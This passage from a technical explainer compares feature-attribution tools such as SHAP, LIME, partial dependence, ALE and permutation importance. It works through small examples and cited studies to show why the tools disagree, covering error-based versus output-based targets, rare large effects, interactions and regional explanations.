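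- variation of predictions: v(S) = the variance of F_S(X) over all cases
- error: v(S) = minus the average loss of F_S(X) as a prediction of Y

The minus sign in the last game gives a higher value to a set of features that predicts better.

The model f = 2·x1 + x2 from the first section shows how the games relate. Its features are independent and equal to −1 or 1, and the model is exact. With squared error, and (1, 1) as the single case, the values are:

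| Features kept | One prediction | Variance of predictions | Minus the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| x1 | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| x2 | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| both | 3 | 5 | 0 |

If the analyst keeps only x1, the average prediction is 2·x1, which is 2 for this case. Over the dataset, this prediction has a variance of 4. It misses the outcome by x2, so its average squared error is 1. Adding x1 raises the three values by 2, 4 and 4, whether or not x2 is already included, and adding x2 raises each by 1. The last two columns always differ by 5 because the model is exact. In a model that makes mistakes, the difference can vary.

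SHAP and ICE curves belong to the first game. Fumagalli and colleagues also place partial dependence there, because each point on its curve is F_S with a single feature in S, and the curve repeats the calculation over that feature's range. ALE also describes predictions, by averaging changes in them. LIME explains one prediction too, but the framework does not fully cover it because LIME's weights depend on distances between cases.

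Permutation importance explains the model's errors. None of the five tools directly explains the variance of the model's output. The standard measures for that are the Sobol' indices, which divide the variance among the inputs. Analysts who use the five tools get close to this by summarising their results, for example by taking the spread of a partial dependence curve or averaging SHAP values over cases.

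| Target | Tools | Uses the outcome y? |
|---|---|---|
| One prediction | SHAP, LIME, ICE | no |
| Predictions over the data | partial dependence, ALE, averaged SHAP values, Sobol' indices | no |
| Error | permutation importance, SAGE | yes |

SAGE, in the last row, applies Shapley's formula to a game based on the model's error, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains. The formula is therefore not limited to predictions, and a "Shapley value" can refer to any of the three targets. Covert and colleagues add a fourth game, based on the loss on a single case. Averaging that game's Shapley values over all cases gives the SAGE values.

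Tools that explain the same thing can agree well. Partial dependence and SHAP both describe the model's output, and neither uses the observed outcomes. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* (2020) compared the average size of partial dependence curves with the average size of SHAP values on two real datasets, one on rents and one on bulldozer sales. The top eight features had very similar ranks and magnitudes under both tools.

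### A feature can change predictions without improving them

The gap between output and error is easiest to derive for a linear model. Suppose the true outcome is

Y = β₁·x1 + … + β_d·x_d + noise

and the fitted model is

f = b₁·x1 + … + b_d·x_d.

The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise is unrelated to them. Let r = Y − f be the model's error on a new case before any shuffling. Shuffling feature j replaces xⱼ with a value x′ⱼ from another case, which changes the error to r + bⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ). Its square is

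r² + 2bⱼ·r·(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) + bⱼ²·(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)².

We now average each term over the cases. The first is the original squared error, which permutation importance subtracts. In the second, the average of r·xⱼ is βⱼ − bⱼ, since r contains xⱼ with exactly that coefficient, and the average of r·x′ⱼ is 0. In the third, the average squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance, or 2. The rise in error is therefore

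PIⱼ = 2bⱼ(βⱼ − bⱼ) + 2bⱼ² = 2βⱼbⱼ.

Fisher and colleagues prove a more general formula for linear models, which reduces to this one under the same assumptions. Their formula uses the covariance of Y and xⱼ in place of βⱼ, so the true relationship does not have to be linear. The SHAP value is bⱼ·xⱼ and the partial dependence curve has slope bⱼ, so neither depends on βⱼ.

Suppose only the first feature matters in reality, so β = (1, 0), but the model has coefficients b = (1, 0.8). For normally distributed features, the average of |xⱼ| is about 0.80, and the results are:

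| Quantity | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of partial dependence | 1 | 0.8 |
| Average absolute SHAP value | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Permutation importance on new data | 2 | 0 |
| SAGE value | 1 | −0.64 |

x2 is nearly as important as x1 in the first two rows, but irrelevant by permutation importance. The model adds 0.8·x2 to every prediction, but x2 is unrelated to the outcome, so shuffling it only replaces noise with other noise of the same size.

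The last row shows that two error-based measures can also differ. SAGE replaces x2 with its average effect, which removes the noise and lowers the squared error by 0.64, so x2 gets a negative score. In general, the SAGE value under these assumptions is 2βⱼbⱼ − bⱼ². The same difference explains why permutation importance gave 8 and 2 for the model 2·x1 + x2, while the error column in the table of games gives 4 and 1. Shuffling inserts one random value at a time, and that randomness adds to the error, whereas the game averages the predictions before computing the loss.

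A permutation importance of zero is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a feature. If x2 were a loan applicant's sex, an auditor who relied on permutation importance would clear a model that shifts every applicant's score by sex. However, an engineer who wants to drop features that do not improve accuracy would be right to rely on the same result.

In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) fitted boosted trees to 20 features and an outcome, all drawn independently of one another, so the best possible model would have predicted the same average every time. With little training data, the trees fitted noise. Average SHAP values showed which features the trees used, while permutation importance on test data showed that all 20 were irrelevant. Molnar and colleagues recommend permutation importance on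 test data to find which features help a model generalise, and SHAP to find which features it relies on to make predictions.

### Training data and test data

The useless feature in the linear example, x2, would get a positive score if the analyst computed permutation importance on the training data. Suppose least squares produced the coefficients and the features were uncorrelated in the training sample, each with variance 1. Each coefficient then equals the sample covariance between its feature and the outcome, so a coefficient of 0.8 for x2 means that x2 and y had a covariance of 0.8 by chance. This covariance replaces β₂ in the formula, and permutation importance on the training data is 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.28 instead of 0.

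Such accidents are not rare in small samples. With 20 cases and noise of standard deviation 2, a useless feature gets a coefficient of at least 0.8, positive or negative, by chance about 7% of the time. Models more flexible than a straight line can fit noise in more ways.

Breiman avoided the problem by testing each tree on its out-of-bag cases, but *A Generalized Variable Importance Metric and Estimator for Black Box Machine Learning* (2022) states that most studies estimated permutation importance from training error. In its simulations, which used 100 cases and a growing number of irrelevant features, training error gave biased scores for overfitted models, especially for the irrelevant features. Even with validation data, a linear model in the same simulations failed to show the importance of one relevant feature, because the model had the wrong form and permutation importance reflects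 only what a model has learned from a feature.

The choice between training and test data affects SHAP and partial dependence less, because neither compares predictions with outcomes. If the training and test cases have the same distribution, both tools should give about the same result on either set. So if a feature's permutation importance is much lower on test data than on training data, but its SHAP importance is similar on both, this suggests that the model has used the feature to fit noise.

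### When output and error coincide

If the model predicts every outcome exactly, the gap disappears, and permutation importance under squared error equals the average squared change in the prediction, as it did for 2·x1 + x2. This is because the original loss is zero and the outcome in the shuffled loss equals the original prediction. Borgonovo and colleagues also show that this average is twice the feature's total index, which is the part of the output's variance that remains, on average, once all the other features are fixed. The result holds for both marginal and conditional replacement, each with its own version of the index.

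In the linear example, noise in the outcome doesn't matter as long as the coefficients are right. If bⱼ = βⱼ, permutation importance is 2bⱼ², which depends only on the model. Wrong coefficients cause the gap between explaining the model's error and explaining its output.

When permutation and SHAP rankings conflict, we can test whether the model's errors are a major cause by replacing the recorded outcomes y with the model's predictions f(x) and computing permutation importance again. The model predicts these artificial outcomes exactly, so the scores now describe its output. For b = (1, 0.8), the scores change from (2, 0) to (2, 1.28). If the conflict with SHAP shrinks a great deal, as it does here, the model's errors were a large part of the cause.

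Some analysts treat the two targets as interchangeable. Wang, Mao and colleagues, in *A Model Explanation Framework Aligning Shapley Contributions and Permutation Feature Importance*, trained boosted trees on a public dataset of 1,470 employees to predict which of them would leave. They took the permutation ranking, based on accuracy on held-out cases, as the "ground truth" and chose between two versions of SHAP by how well each matched it. Even for the version they chose, only four of the top ten features were also in the permutation top ten. Monthly income ranked first by SHAP but was missing from the permutation list. Among the top 20 features, the overlap was 75%.

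The SHAP and permutation rankings would differ for any model that had fitted some noise, so those mismatches do not show that SHAP was wrong. Correlated features may also have contributed, as monthly income and job level had a correlation of 0.95. The permutation ranking is doubtful even as a guide to what it is meant to measure, because it puts the employee number, presumably an arbitrary identifier, in tenth place.

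*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), a study of group cooperation, uses separate measures for the model's performance and its predictions. It uses permutation importance on validation data to measure what a feature adds to predictive performance, with 30 shuffles per feature to show the uncertainty. It uses SHAP values to measure how, and in which direction, a feature changes the predictions.

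A feature's usefulness can change while the model stays the same, as when β changes in the linear example but b does not. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) demonstrates this with SHAP values for the loss on each case. A model trained on one year of data predicted how long hospital procedures would take over the following three years. At first, a feature recording atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, lowered the loss. It gradually became less useful and eventually raised the loss, because new technology and staffing had changed the length of the procedures.

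The researchers also swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data, to imitate a software bug. The model's overall error did not reveal the swap, but the loss attributed to one of the rooms changed clearly when the swap began. SHAP values for the predictions would have been a poor way to detect the problem in both situations, because they do not use the actual durations.

### One case against the whole dataset

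Tools that explain the model's output can still conflict if one describes a single case and another describes all of them. Suppose feature A is present in 1% of cases and adds 10 to the prediction, while feature B is 0.5 or −0.5 with equal chance:

f = 10·A + B

The features are independent. The average of 10·A is 0.1, so the SHAP value of A is 9.9 when A is present and −0.1 when it is absent. The SHAP value of B is always 0.5 or −0.5. In absolute value, A's attribution is about 20 times B's in the 1% of cases where A is present, and B's is larger in the other 99%.

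A global ranking has to combine these cases. For A, the average absolute value is 0.01 × 9.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.198, well below the 0.5 for B. Averaging the squares instead gives 0.01 × 98.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.99 for A and 0.25 for B, which reverses the order. The average squares add up to 1.24, the variance of the predictions, so they match the variance game for this model, while the average absolute values don't add up to any such quantity.

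The permutation importance ranking reverses in the same way when the analyst changes the loss function. Assume the model is exact. Shuffling changes a case's value of A with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198, and each change moves the prediction by 10. Shuffling changes B half the time, and each change moves the prediction by 1.

| Measure | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, case with A present | 9.9 | 0.5 | A |
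| SHAP, average absolute value | 0.198 | 0.5 | B |
| SHAP, average square | 0.99 | 0.25 | A |
| Permutation importance, squared error | 1.98 | 0.5 | A |
| Permutation importance, absolute error | 0.198 | 0.5 | B |

With their most common settings, squared error for permutation importance and absolute values for SHAP, the two tools rank different features first, as they did for the rare large values of x1 in the first section. Model error, interactions and correlation can't cause this disagreement, because the model is exact and additive and its features are independent. The tools agree when their settings match, and both rank A first with squares and B first with absolute values. The choice between squares and absolute values should depend on whether a rare large effect matters more to the user than a frequent small one. A hospital looking for dangerous drug reactions would want A at the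 top.

Real data contain many features like A. *Explainable AI for Trees* analysed a model of mortality risk for 14,407 people and found long tails of high SHAP values for many medical tests, so a test with little importance overall could be extremely important for a few people. These rare large effects always raised the predicted risk. The paper proposes plotting one dot per person for each feature, to show how large an effect is separately from how common it is.

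Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) encountered the problem in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, a study of reward models, which score chatbot responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. They trained a small neural network to predict how well reward models judged pairs of responses and used SHAP to explain the network. One feature, which recorded a violation of a safety policy, was active in only 0.57% of pairs, and its average absolute SHAP value rounded to 0.00. Yet when the network predicted performance on pairs the reward models had trained on, the feature ranked 2.83 on average in the pairs where it was active.

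This average was a harmonic mean, the inverse of the average of 1/rank, which gives extra weight to cases where a feature ranks near the top. For ranks of 1 and 4, the harmonic mean is 1.6 and the ordinary mean is 2.5. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that average absolute SHAP values are inappropriate for features that are rarely active. Their alternative also has a weakness, since it ranked several rare demographic groups near the top. The network may have fitted noise because each group had so few cases, and SHAP measures a feature's influence on predictions even when that influence comes from fitted noise.

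A small average can also mislead analysts who use it to discard features. Suppose x2 is an exact copy of x1, both are −1 or 1, and a model returns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. On the data, the model always returns 1. Revealing x1 first, with marginal replacement for x2, lowers the average prediction from 1 to 0.5, and revealing x2 then restores it to 1. Reversing the order swaps their contributions, so both SHAP values are 0 in every case. But if the analyst discards x1 by fixing it at 1, the prediction changes to 0 for half of the cases.

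Bhattacharjee (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, proves that a small average absolute SHAP value does justify discarding a feature if the analyst first shuffles every column of the data independently. In the example, shuffling creates cases where the two features don't match, and each feature's average rises from 0 to 0.25.

### Is a SHAP value really local?

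SHAP's reference is an average over the background data, so cases very different from the one being explained can affect the result. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a flaw and proposes a replacement.

The simulation had three groups of patients with two measurements each, x1 and x2. In the first dataset, the outcome was x1 + 0.2·x2 for everyone. In the second, it was x1 − 0.05·x1·x2 for group C and unchanged for the others. SHAP and LIME were each used to explain the prediction for a patient at the centre of group A, where both measurements are 0 and the model behaves the same way in both datasets. From the first dataset to the second, the SHAP value of x1 rose and that of x2 went from positive to negative. LIME's results were more consistent. The pattern was much the same for neural networks trained on the data and for the exact formulas, so training error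 does not explain it.

The observation is correct, but it follows from the definition of SHAP values, which add up to the gap between a prediction and the average prediction. If the average changes, so does the gap, and at least one SHAP value must change too. For example, the one-feature model f = 2x has an average prediction of 0 on the data −1, 0 and 1. Its prediction at x = 0 is also 0, so the SHAP value there is 0. Adding a distant case at x = 4 raises the average prediction to 2 and lowers the SHAP value at x = 0 to −2, although the model is the same and its slope is still 2. The new value is a sensible explanation of why the prediction is below average, but it is misleading about how the prediction would respond to a small change in x.

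VARSHAP perturbs the case with normally distributed noise and measures how much the variance of the predictions falls when the analyst fixes a feature at its actual value. Shapley's formula then divides the total reduction among the features. The noise for each feature has a variance of α times the feature's variance in the training data, where α is a setting that controls how local the explanation is. For a linear model with coefficient w, the attribution is

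−w² · α · (variance of the feature).

This formula shows that VARSHAP, with the proposed noise, also depends on distant cases. In the one-feature example, adding the case at x = 4 raises the variance of x from 2/3 to 3.5. This increases the size of the VARSHAP attribution fivefold, from 2.67α to 14α, even though the model and the case being explained are unchanged. The patient simulation could not reveal this because its two datasets had different outcome formulas but the same spread of measurements. An analyst could avoid the dependence by choosing the noise without reference to the data.

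The formula also doesn't contain the values of the case, so in a linear model VARSHAP gives every case the same attributions. These are all negative or zero, so they cannot show whether a feature raised or lowered a particular prediction. For f = 10·A + B, their sizes are 0.99α for A and 0.25α for B, which are the average squared SHAP values from the table multiplied by α. VARSHAP was designed to be more local than SHAP, but in a linear model it reproduces a summary of the whole dataset. In non-linear models, its attributions vary from case to case.

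Gajewski and colleagues also compared the methods on three real datasets, using measures of faithfulness, robustness and simplicity. The best versions of VARSHAP had an average rank of 3.39, against 3.74 for KernelSHAP with replacement values drawn from data and 5.51 or worse for LIME. But KernelSHAP ranked first on three of the six faithfulness measures, and VARSHAP on none. VARSHAP did better on simplicity and on two of the three robustness measures. An explanation scores well on robustness if it changes little when the case changes slightly, so an attribution that is the same for every case would get a perfect score.

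## How each tool treats interactions between features

Two tools that explain the same target can still disagree if the model contains interactions. An interaction belongs to several features jointly, so a tool that reports one number per feature has to leave it out, divide it or count it more than once. Partial dependence leaves it out, SHAP divides it equally among the features involved, and permutation importance counts it in full for each of them.

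### Splitting a model into main effects and interactions

The functional decomposition of a model splits it into a constant, main effects and interactions. Take the rent model from the explanation of SHAP, with its average prediction of 1,000 dollars, and suppose that every flat is either large or small and either central or outlying. The four combinations are equally common, and the model predicts these rents:

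| | Central | Outlying | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,100 | 1,020 | 1,060 |
| Small | 940 | 940 | 940 |
| Average | 1,020 | 980 | 1,000 |

The analyst extracts the simplest terms first:

1. The constant is the average prediction, 1,000.
2. The main effect of area is the average for that size minus the constant, which is +60 for large flats and −60 for small ones.
3. The main effect of district is +20 for central flats and −20 for outlying ones, by the same calculation.
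4. The interaction is whatever remains. For a large central flat it is 1,100 − 1,000 − 60 − 20 = 20. It is also 20 for a small outlying flat, and −20 for the other two.

With more features, the procedure continues to sets of three, four and so on. If F_S(x) is the average prediction when the features in S keep their values, the term for S is

f_S(x) = F_S(x) − Σ_T f_T(x)

where T runs over all smaller sets contained in S, including the empty set. A model with ten features has 1,024 terms, although many may be zero. The terms here use marginal replacement. Conditional replacement gives different terms when features are correlated.

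The terms also depend on the background data. A large flat rents for 80 dollars more in a central district than in an outlying one, while a small flat rents for the same in both. The main effect of district averages these two differences, so it differs by 40 dollars between the districts. If three quarters of the flats were large, the difference would be 60 dollars for the same model.

### Pure, partial and full effects

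Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three ways of crediting a feature, which differ in how much of the interactions they include:

- The **pure effect** is what the feature adds when no other feature is known. It equals the main effect.
- The **full effect** is what the feature adds when all the others are already known. It equals the main effect plus every interaction that involves the feature.
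- The **partial effect** is the Shapley value. It equals the main effect plus an equal share of each interaction, so 1/2 of an interaction between two features and 1/3 of an interaction among three.

Partial dependence shows pure effects, SHAP partial effects and permutation importance full effects. In the rent model, the three effects of district are:

| Flat | Prediction | Pure | Partial | Full |
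|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, central | 1,100 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Large, outlying | 1,020 | −20 | −30 | −40 |
| Small, central | 940 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Small, outlying | 940 | −20 | −10 | 0 |

A small flat has the same predicted rent in both districts, so the full effect of district is zero. SHAP still gives a small central flat 10 dollars for its location, because district comes before area in half of the orders in Shapley's formula, when the flat could still be large. The calculation is correct, but a tenant would be wrong to read the SHAP value as the saving from moving out of the centre.

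For the large central flat, the three effects of area are 60, 70 and 80 dollars. Adding the matching effects of district gives totals of 80, 100 and 120 dollars. The first total leaves out the interaction of 20 dollars, the second includes it once and the third includes it twice. The prediction is 100 dollars above average, which matches the second total, the sum of the partial effects. Only the partial effects always add up to the gap between the prediction and the average.

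How a tool treats interactions can change even the sign of an attribution. Fumagalli and colleagues used a language model to rate the sentiment of "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect and positive partial and full effects, because its interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable" raised the score. In a model of California house prices, median income had almost no pure effect on the variance of the predictions but a strong full effect, mainly through interactions with latitude and longitude.

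Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, prove that under mild conditions, three choices determine any attribution method that works by removing features: the behaviour to explain, the way to decompose the model, and the weights for combining the results. This includes methods that weren't designed with game theory in mind. Two methods that explain the same behaviour and use the same decomposition can therefore differ only in their weights.

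### An example in which the top feature changes

Let

f = x1 + 1.5·x2·x3

where the features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. For any fixed x2, the product 1.5·x2·x3 averages zero because x3 does. So x2 has no main effect, and neither does x3. The decomposition consists of the main effect x1 and the interaction 1.5·x2·x3.

To compare the tools on one scale, we square each feature's effect and average over the cases. The average of x2²·x3² is 1, so the result is the squared coefficient. SHAP gives x2 and x3 half of the interaction each, or 0.75·x2·x3, which results in 0.75², or about 0.56. The full interaction, 1.5·x2·x3, results in 1.5², or 2.25.

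| Feature | Partial dependence | SHAP | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| x3 | 0 | 0.56 | 2.25 |

SHAP and partial dependence rank x1 first, while permutation importance ranks it last. Because the model is exact, standard permutation importance with squared error would double every number in the last column without changing the ranking.

The conflict depends on the size of the interaction. With a coefficient c in place of 1.5, permutation importance ranks x2 and x3 above x1 once c exceeds 1, but SHAP does so only once c exceeds 2. Between these values, the two tools rank different features first. If the interaction were c·x2·x3·x4, SHAP would divide it equally among the three features, and its threshold would rise to 3. Partial dependence ranks x1 first however large c is.

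ALE also gives a flat curve for x2. Moving a case across a narrow interval in x2 changes its prediction by 1.5·x3 times the interval's width. Since x3 is as often negative as positive, these changes average to zero in every interval, apart from sampling noise. When features are independent, ALE and partial dependence both recover the main effect, so they agree here.

LIME gives a slope that depends on the case. If its artificial cases lie symmetrically around the case, the slope for x2 is 1.5 times that case's value of x3. It is 3 where x3 = 2 and −3 where x3 = −2. For a case with x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x3 = 2, the prediction is 4 and the tools report:

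| Quantity | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence or ALE, height above average | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP value | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| LIME slope | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| LIME slope times distance from the mean | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Full effect | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The model treats x2 and x3 identically, but LIME gives x2 a larger slope because a small change in x2 is multiplied by the value of x3, which is larger than that of x2. Converting the slopes into contributions makes the two features equal and gives the full effects. These contributions add up to 7, while the prediction is only 4 above average.

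### How ICE curves reveal interactions

The partial dependence curve for x2 is flat, as it would be for a feature the model ignores, but the ICE curves it averages are straight lines with slope 1.5·x3. They rise for cases with x3 = 1 and fall equally steeply for cases with x3 = −1.

In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) show a similar pattern in a model of hourly bike rentals. The ICE curves for hour of day have different shapes on working and non-working days, and the average curve represents neither group well.

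The spread of the ICE curves also measures the interaction. Shifting each curve to have a mean of zero removes the effects that the other features have on their own. The variance of the shifted curves at each value of x2 is 2.25·x2², which averages 2.25 over the data. This average equals the gap between permutation importance and partial dependence for x2 in the squared table. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger and colleagues prove that the average variance and the gap, each summed over all features, are equal whenever the features are independent. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) takes the square root of such an average, which here would give a typical deviation of 1.5 in the units of the prediction.

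ICE curves do not show which other feature is involved in an interaction. Colouring each curve by the value of the suspected feature can help, but patterns are hard to see when many features interact. Friedman's H-statistic measures the share of prediction variance that comes from one feature's interactions with all the others. In the example, its squared form is 2.25/3.25 = 0.69 for x2 and x3, and 0 for x1.

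There is no agreed threshold for a high H-statistic, and accidental interactions in a fitted model can raise it. In a simulation by Herbinger and colleagues, the statistic was above zero even for a feature with no influence on the outcome. They propose a check called PINT, which shuffles the outcomes, refits the model many times and records how much the local effects vary when there is nothing to learn. A feature counts as interacting only if its local effects vary more than this in the original model. In the simulation, PINT nearly always selected the two features that had interactions and never selected the others.

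### When partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance must agree

In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) prove that partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance disagree only if the model has interactions. They use the decomposition to show that all three attributions contain the feature's main effect and differ only in how they weight the interactions. An additive model has no interactions, so all three reduce to the main effect. This holds even if features are correlated, as long as every tool uses marginal replacement.

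The proof also shows how much the tools disagree when there are interactions. Laberge and colleagues take the squared differences between two tools' local attributions, add them up over the features and average over the cases. If the features are independent, the result is a weighted sum of the variances of the interactions, with weights that depend on the number of features k in each interaction:

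| Pair of tools | Weight | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence and SHAP | 1/k | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| SHAP and permutation | (k − 1)²/k | 1/2 | 4/3 |
| Partial dependence and permutation | k | 2 | 3 |

The interaction between x2 and x3 has a variance of 2.25, so partial dependence and permutation importance differ by 4.5, and each differs from SHAP by 1.125. When an interaction involves more features, each feature's share of it is smaller, so SHAP moves closer to partial dependence and further from permutation importance.

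The theorem requires all three tools to use the same background data. It also requires the global scores to be the variance of the partial dependence curve and the average squared SHAP value. Ordinary use often violates these conditions. For example, SHAP software normally averages absolute values instead of squares, which can change the ranking even in an additive model, as it did for 10·A + B.

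Permutation importance needs two changes. Laberge and colleagues average the predictions over all replacement values before squaring, instead of squaring the error after each replacement. They also measure the distance from the model's original prediction instead of from the true outcome. The second change matters only if the model's errors are related to the features, for instance because the model has fitted noise.

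So a conflict between a standard SHAP ranking and a standard permutation ranking doesn't prove that the model has interactions. An analyst can draw that conclusion only from the versions covered by the theorem.

Laberge and colleagues left out ALE because its estimate depends on how the analyst divides the feature into intervals. In theory, ALE agrees with the other three tools on any additive model, but its estimate may differ from theirs. Suppose f = x1² and a single interval runs from 0 to 2. The estimated rise across the interval is 4, so a straight line between the edges gives a rise of 2 at x1 = 1, where the true rise is 1. Any difference between ALE and partial dependence could come from the intervals or from interactions, and the two causes are hard to separate.

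### Working days in a bike-rental model

Laberge and colleagues trained a random forest to predict hourly bike rentals from ten features describing the time and the weather. The feature "working day" ranked second by permutation importance and fourth by SHAP, but had no importance by partial dependence.

The ranking follows from how the model uses the working-day feature. The hour has its largest effect at rush hours on working days and in the afternoon on other days. Whether a day is a working day therefore matters a great deal at a given hour, but the differences cancel out when partial dependence averages over all hours. The interaction between working day and hour was the strongest in the model, more than three times as strong as the next strongest, between hour and temperature.

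An analyst who sees only the partial dependence plot might drop the working-day feature, while one who sees only the permutation ranking might expect rentals to be generally higher or lower on working days. Laberge and colleagues recommend reporting the three importance scores side by side, because a large gap between them points to an interaction.

### Splitting the data into regions

A complicated model may be nearly additive within parts of the data. Laberge and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts x0 if x1 is at least 0 and x2 otherwise, where all features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. On the squared scale, x1 has an importance of 0 by partial dependence, 1/24 by SHAP and 1/6 by permutation, where it ties with x0 and x2 for the highest importance. If we split the data at x1 = 0, the model is x0 in one region and x2 in the other. Within each region, all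 three tools give the active feature an importance of 1/3 and every other feature 0.

Their method, FD-Trees, finds such regions with a decision tree. At each step, the algorithm tries splitting the data at various values of the features that interact most, and keeps the split that leaves the weakest interactions. The analyst then explains each final region separately, using only its own cases as background data. Three measures of interaction strength can guide the splits:

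- the squared gap between the model and the sum of its constant and main effects
- the disagreement between partial dependence and permutation importance
- the spread of the centred ICE curves

The third measure comes from GADGET, which Herbinger, Wright and colleagues introduced in 2023. GADGET also works with SHAP and with ALE, where it uses the spread of the prediction changes within each interval. In one test, the outcome rose by 3 per unit of x1 when x3 was positive and fell by 3 otherwise. A neural network trained on these data had a nearly flat partial dependence curve for x1. A single split at x3 = −0.003 removed 98.6% of the spread in x1's ICE curves.

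SHAP divides each interaction among the features involved, which can make interactions harder for GADGET to find. In another test, the slope of x1 depended on up to three other features at once. Over 30 repetitions with a boosted-tree model, GADGET split the data again after the first split at least 90% of the time when it used partial dependence or ALE, but only 10% of the time when it used SHAP values computed once for the whole dataset. The rate was lower with SHAP because each feature gets a smaller share of an interaction that involves more features. Recomputing the SHAP values in every new region raised the rate to 87%, but this can be slow.

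Laberge and colleagues tested FD-Trees on six datasets, covering incomes, credit defaults, bank marketing, a robot arm, bike rentals and California house prices. For each dataset they trained five random forests and five boosted-tree models, or 60 models in all. They fitted nine trees to each model, one for every combination of the three measures and a maximum depth of one, two or three splits, for a total of 540 trees.

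Comparing disagreement only before and after the splits would have been misleading. Predictions vary less within a small region than over the whole dataset, which shrinks both the attributions and the differences between them. Even trees with random splits reduced disagreement. Laberge and colleagues therefore also compared FD-Trees with ordinary decision trees fitted to the model's predictions, which make the attributions as small as possible. The ordinary trees produced the smallest attributions, but FD-Trees reduced disagreement significantly more. This is good evidence that disagreement fell because interactions were weaker, and not just because the attributions were smaller.

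The choice among the three measures mattered less. Their results differed significantly in 7 of 12 comparisons, and the trees guided by the disagreement between partial dependence and permutation importance did best in all 7.

Many of the regions were easy to interpret. Every tree for the bike-rental models split first on working day. In the income data, every tree for a random forest first separated married from unmarried people. Being older lowered the predicted chance of a high income for married people but raised it for unmarried people. One tree divided California into four regions by latitude and longitude, with Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego and San Jose each in a different region.

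Herbinger and colleagues report in *GRANITE* that, for boosted trees on the bike-rental data, 30% of the disagreement between ICE curves and partial dependence remained after one level of splits, 12% after two and 4% after three. The disagreement between permutation importance and its pure counterpart fell to 42%, 16% and 6% of its original level. Part of each drop would occur with any division into smaller regions.

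### The costs of regional explanations

A reader has to understand each region's definition and its separate explanation. A tree with three levels of splits can have eight regions, each with its own importance ranking. Laberge and colleagues consider this extra work necessary for a faithful account of the model.

Regions work best when an effect changes abruptly. In f = x1 + 1.5·x2·x3, the slope of x2 changes gradually with x3, and no single split can remove the interaction. If we split at x3 = 0, x3 averages about 0.8 in the upper region, so x2 now has a main effect there with a slope of about 1.2. The variance of the interaction falls from 2.25 to 0.82. The importances in that region are:

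| Feature | Partial dependence | SHAP | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1.43 | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| x3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.82 |

All three tools now rank x2 first, but they still disagree about x3. Splitting each region again at x2 = 0 would leave an interaction variance of 0.30, so even four regions wouldn't make the model additive.

In the robot-arm data, the effect of one joint's angle depends on the other angles, and the tools still disagreed about some angles in several of the eight regions. In the marketing data, partial dependence remained a poor guide to the SHAP values in some regions, and Laberge and colleagues suggest that it may be safer not to explain those regions.

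The calculation also takes a lot of computing, because it combines every case's feature values with those of every other case. Laberge and colleagues used samples of 600 cases, which require 3.6 million predictions for ten features. Different samples can lead to different regions. With one level of splits, the regions were very stable on the income and bike-rental data, but a larger sample would have helped on the robot-arm data. The algorithm also picks the best split at each step without looking ahead, so it can miss a better combination of splits. When it splits on a feature, that feature's curve jumps at the boundary between regions even if the model's predictions do not.

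Clustering is another way to form regions. *Regional Explanations* (2026) compares the loss on each case with and without each feature, then groups cases in which similar features matter. Cases in the same group may have quite different feature values. Some cases fit more than one group, and the method labels these undecidable. Herbinger and colleagues prefer decision trees because clusters often lack a simple description.

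### Reporting interactions separately

An analyst can report interactions next to the main effects instead of trying to remove them. *GRANITE* can leave interactions between two features in place and split the data only to remove interactions among three or more features. With this approach, it split the bike-rental data by working day and showed the joint effect of hour and temperature in each region. Temperature mattered less in the morning and at night, and more in the afternoon on days off and at commuting times on working days. A method that had to remove this interaction would have needed many more regions, because the effect of temperature changes gradually over the day.

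*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) reports two numbers for each feature in a prediction: the standalone effect, which is the pure effect, and the interaction effect, which is the difference between the full and pure effects. In a model of medical insurance charges, smoking had a large standalone effect, and its interaction effect changed sign at a body-mass index of 30. A single SHAP value would have combined these two effects.

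Oh also labels how the other features change a feature's effect. In the rent model, the labels for district would be:

- **amplified** for both kinds of large flat, where the district matters twice as much as it does on average
- **gated** for a small central flat, because its size switches off the benefit of the location
- **redundant** for a small outlying flat, because its size alone already lowers the rent to 940

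Features that act the same way alone and in combination are "standalone", features whose effect changes direction are "reversed", and those with no relevant effect are "inactive".

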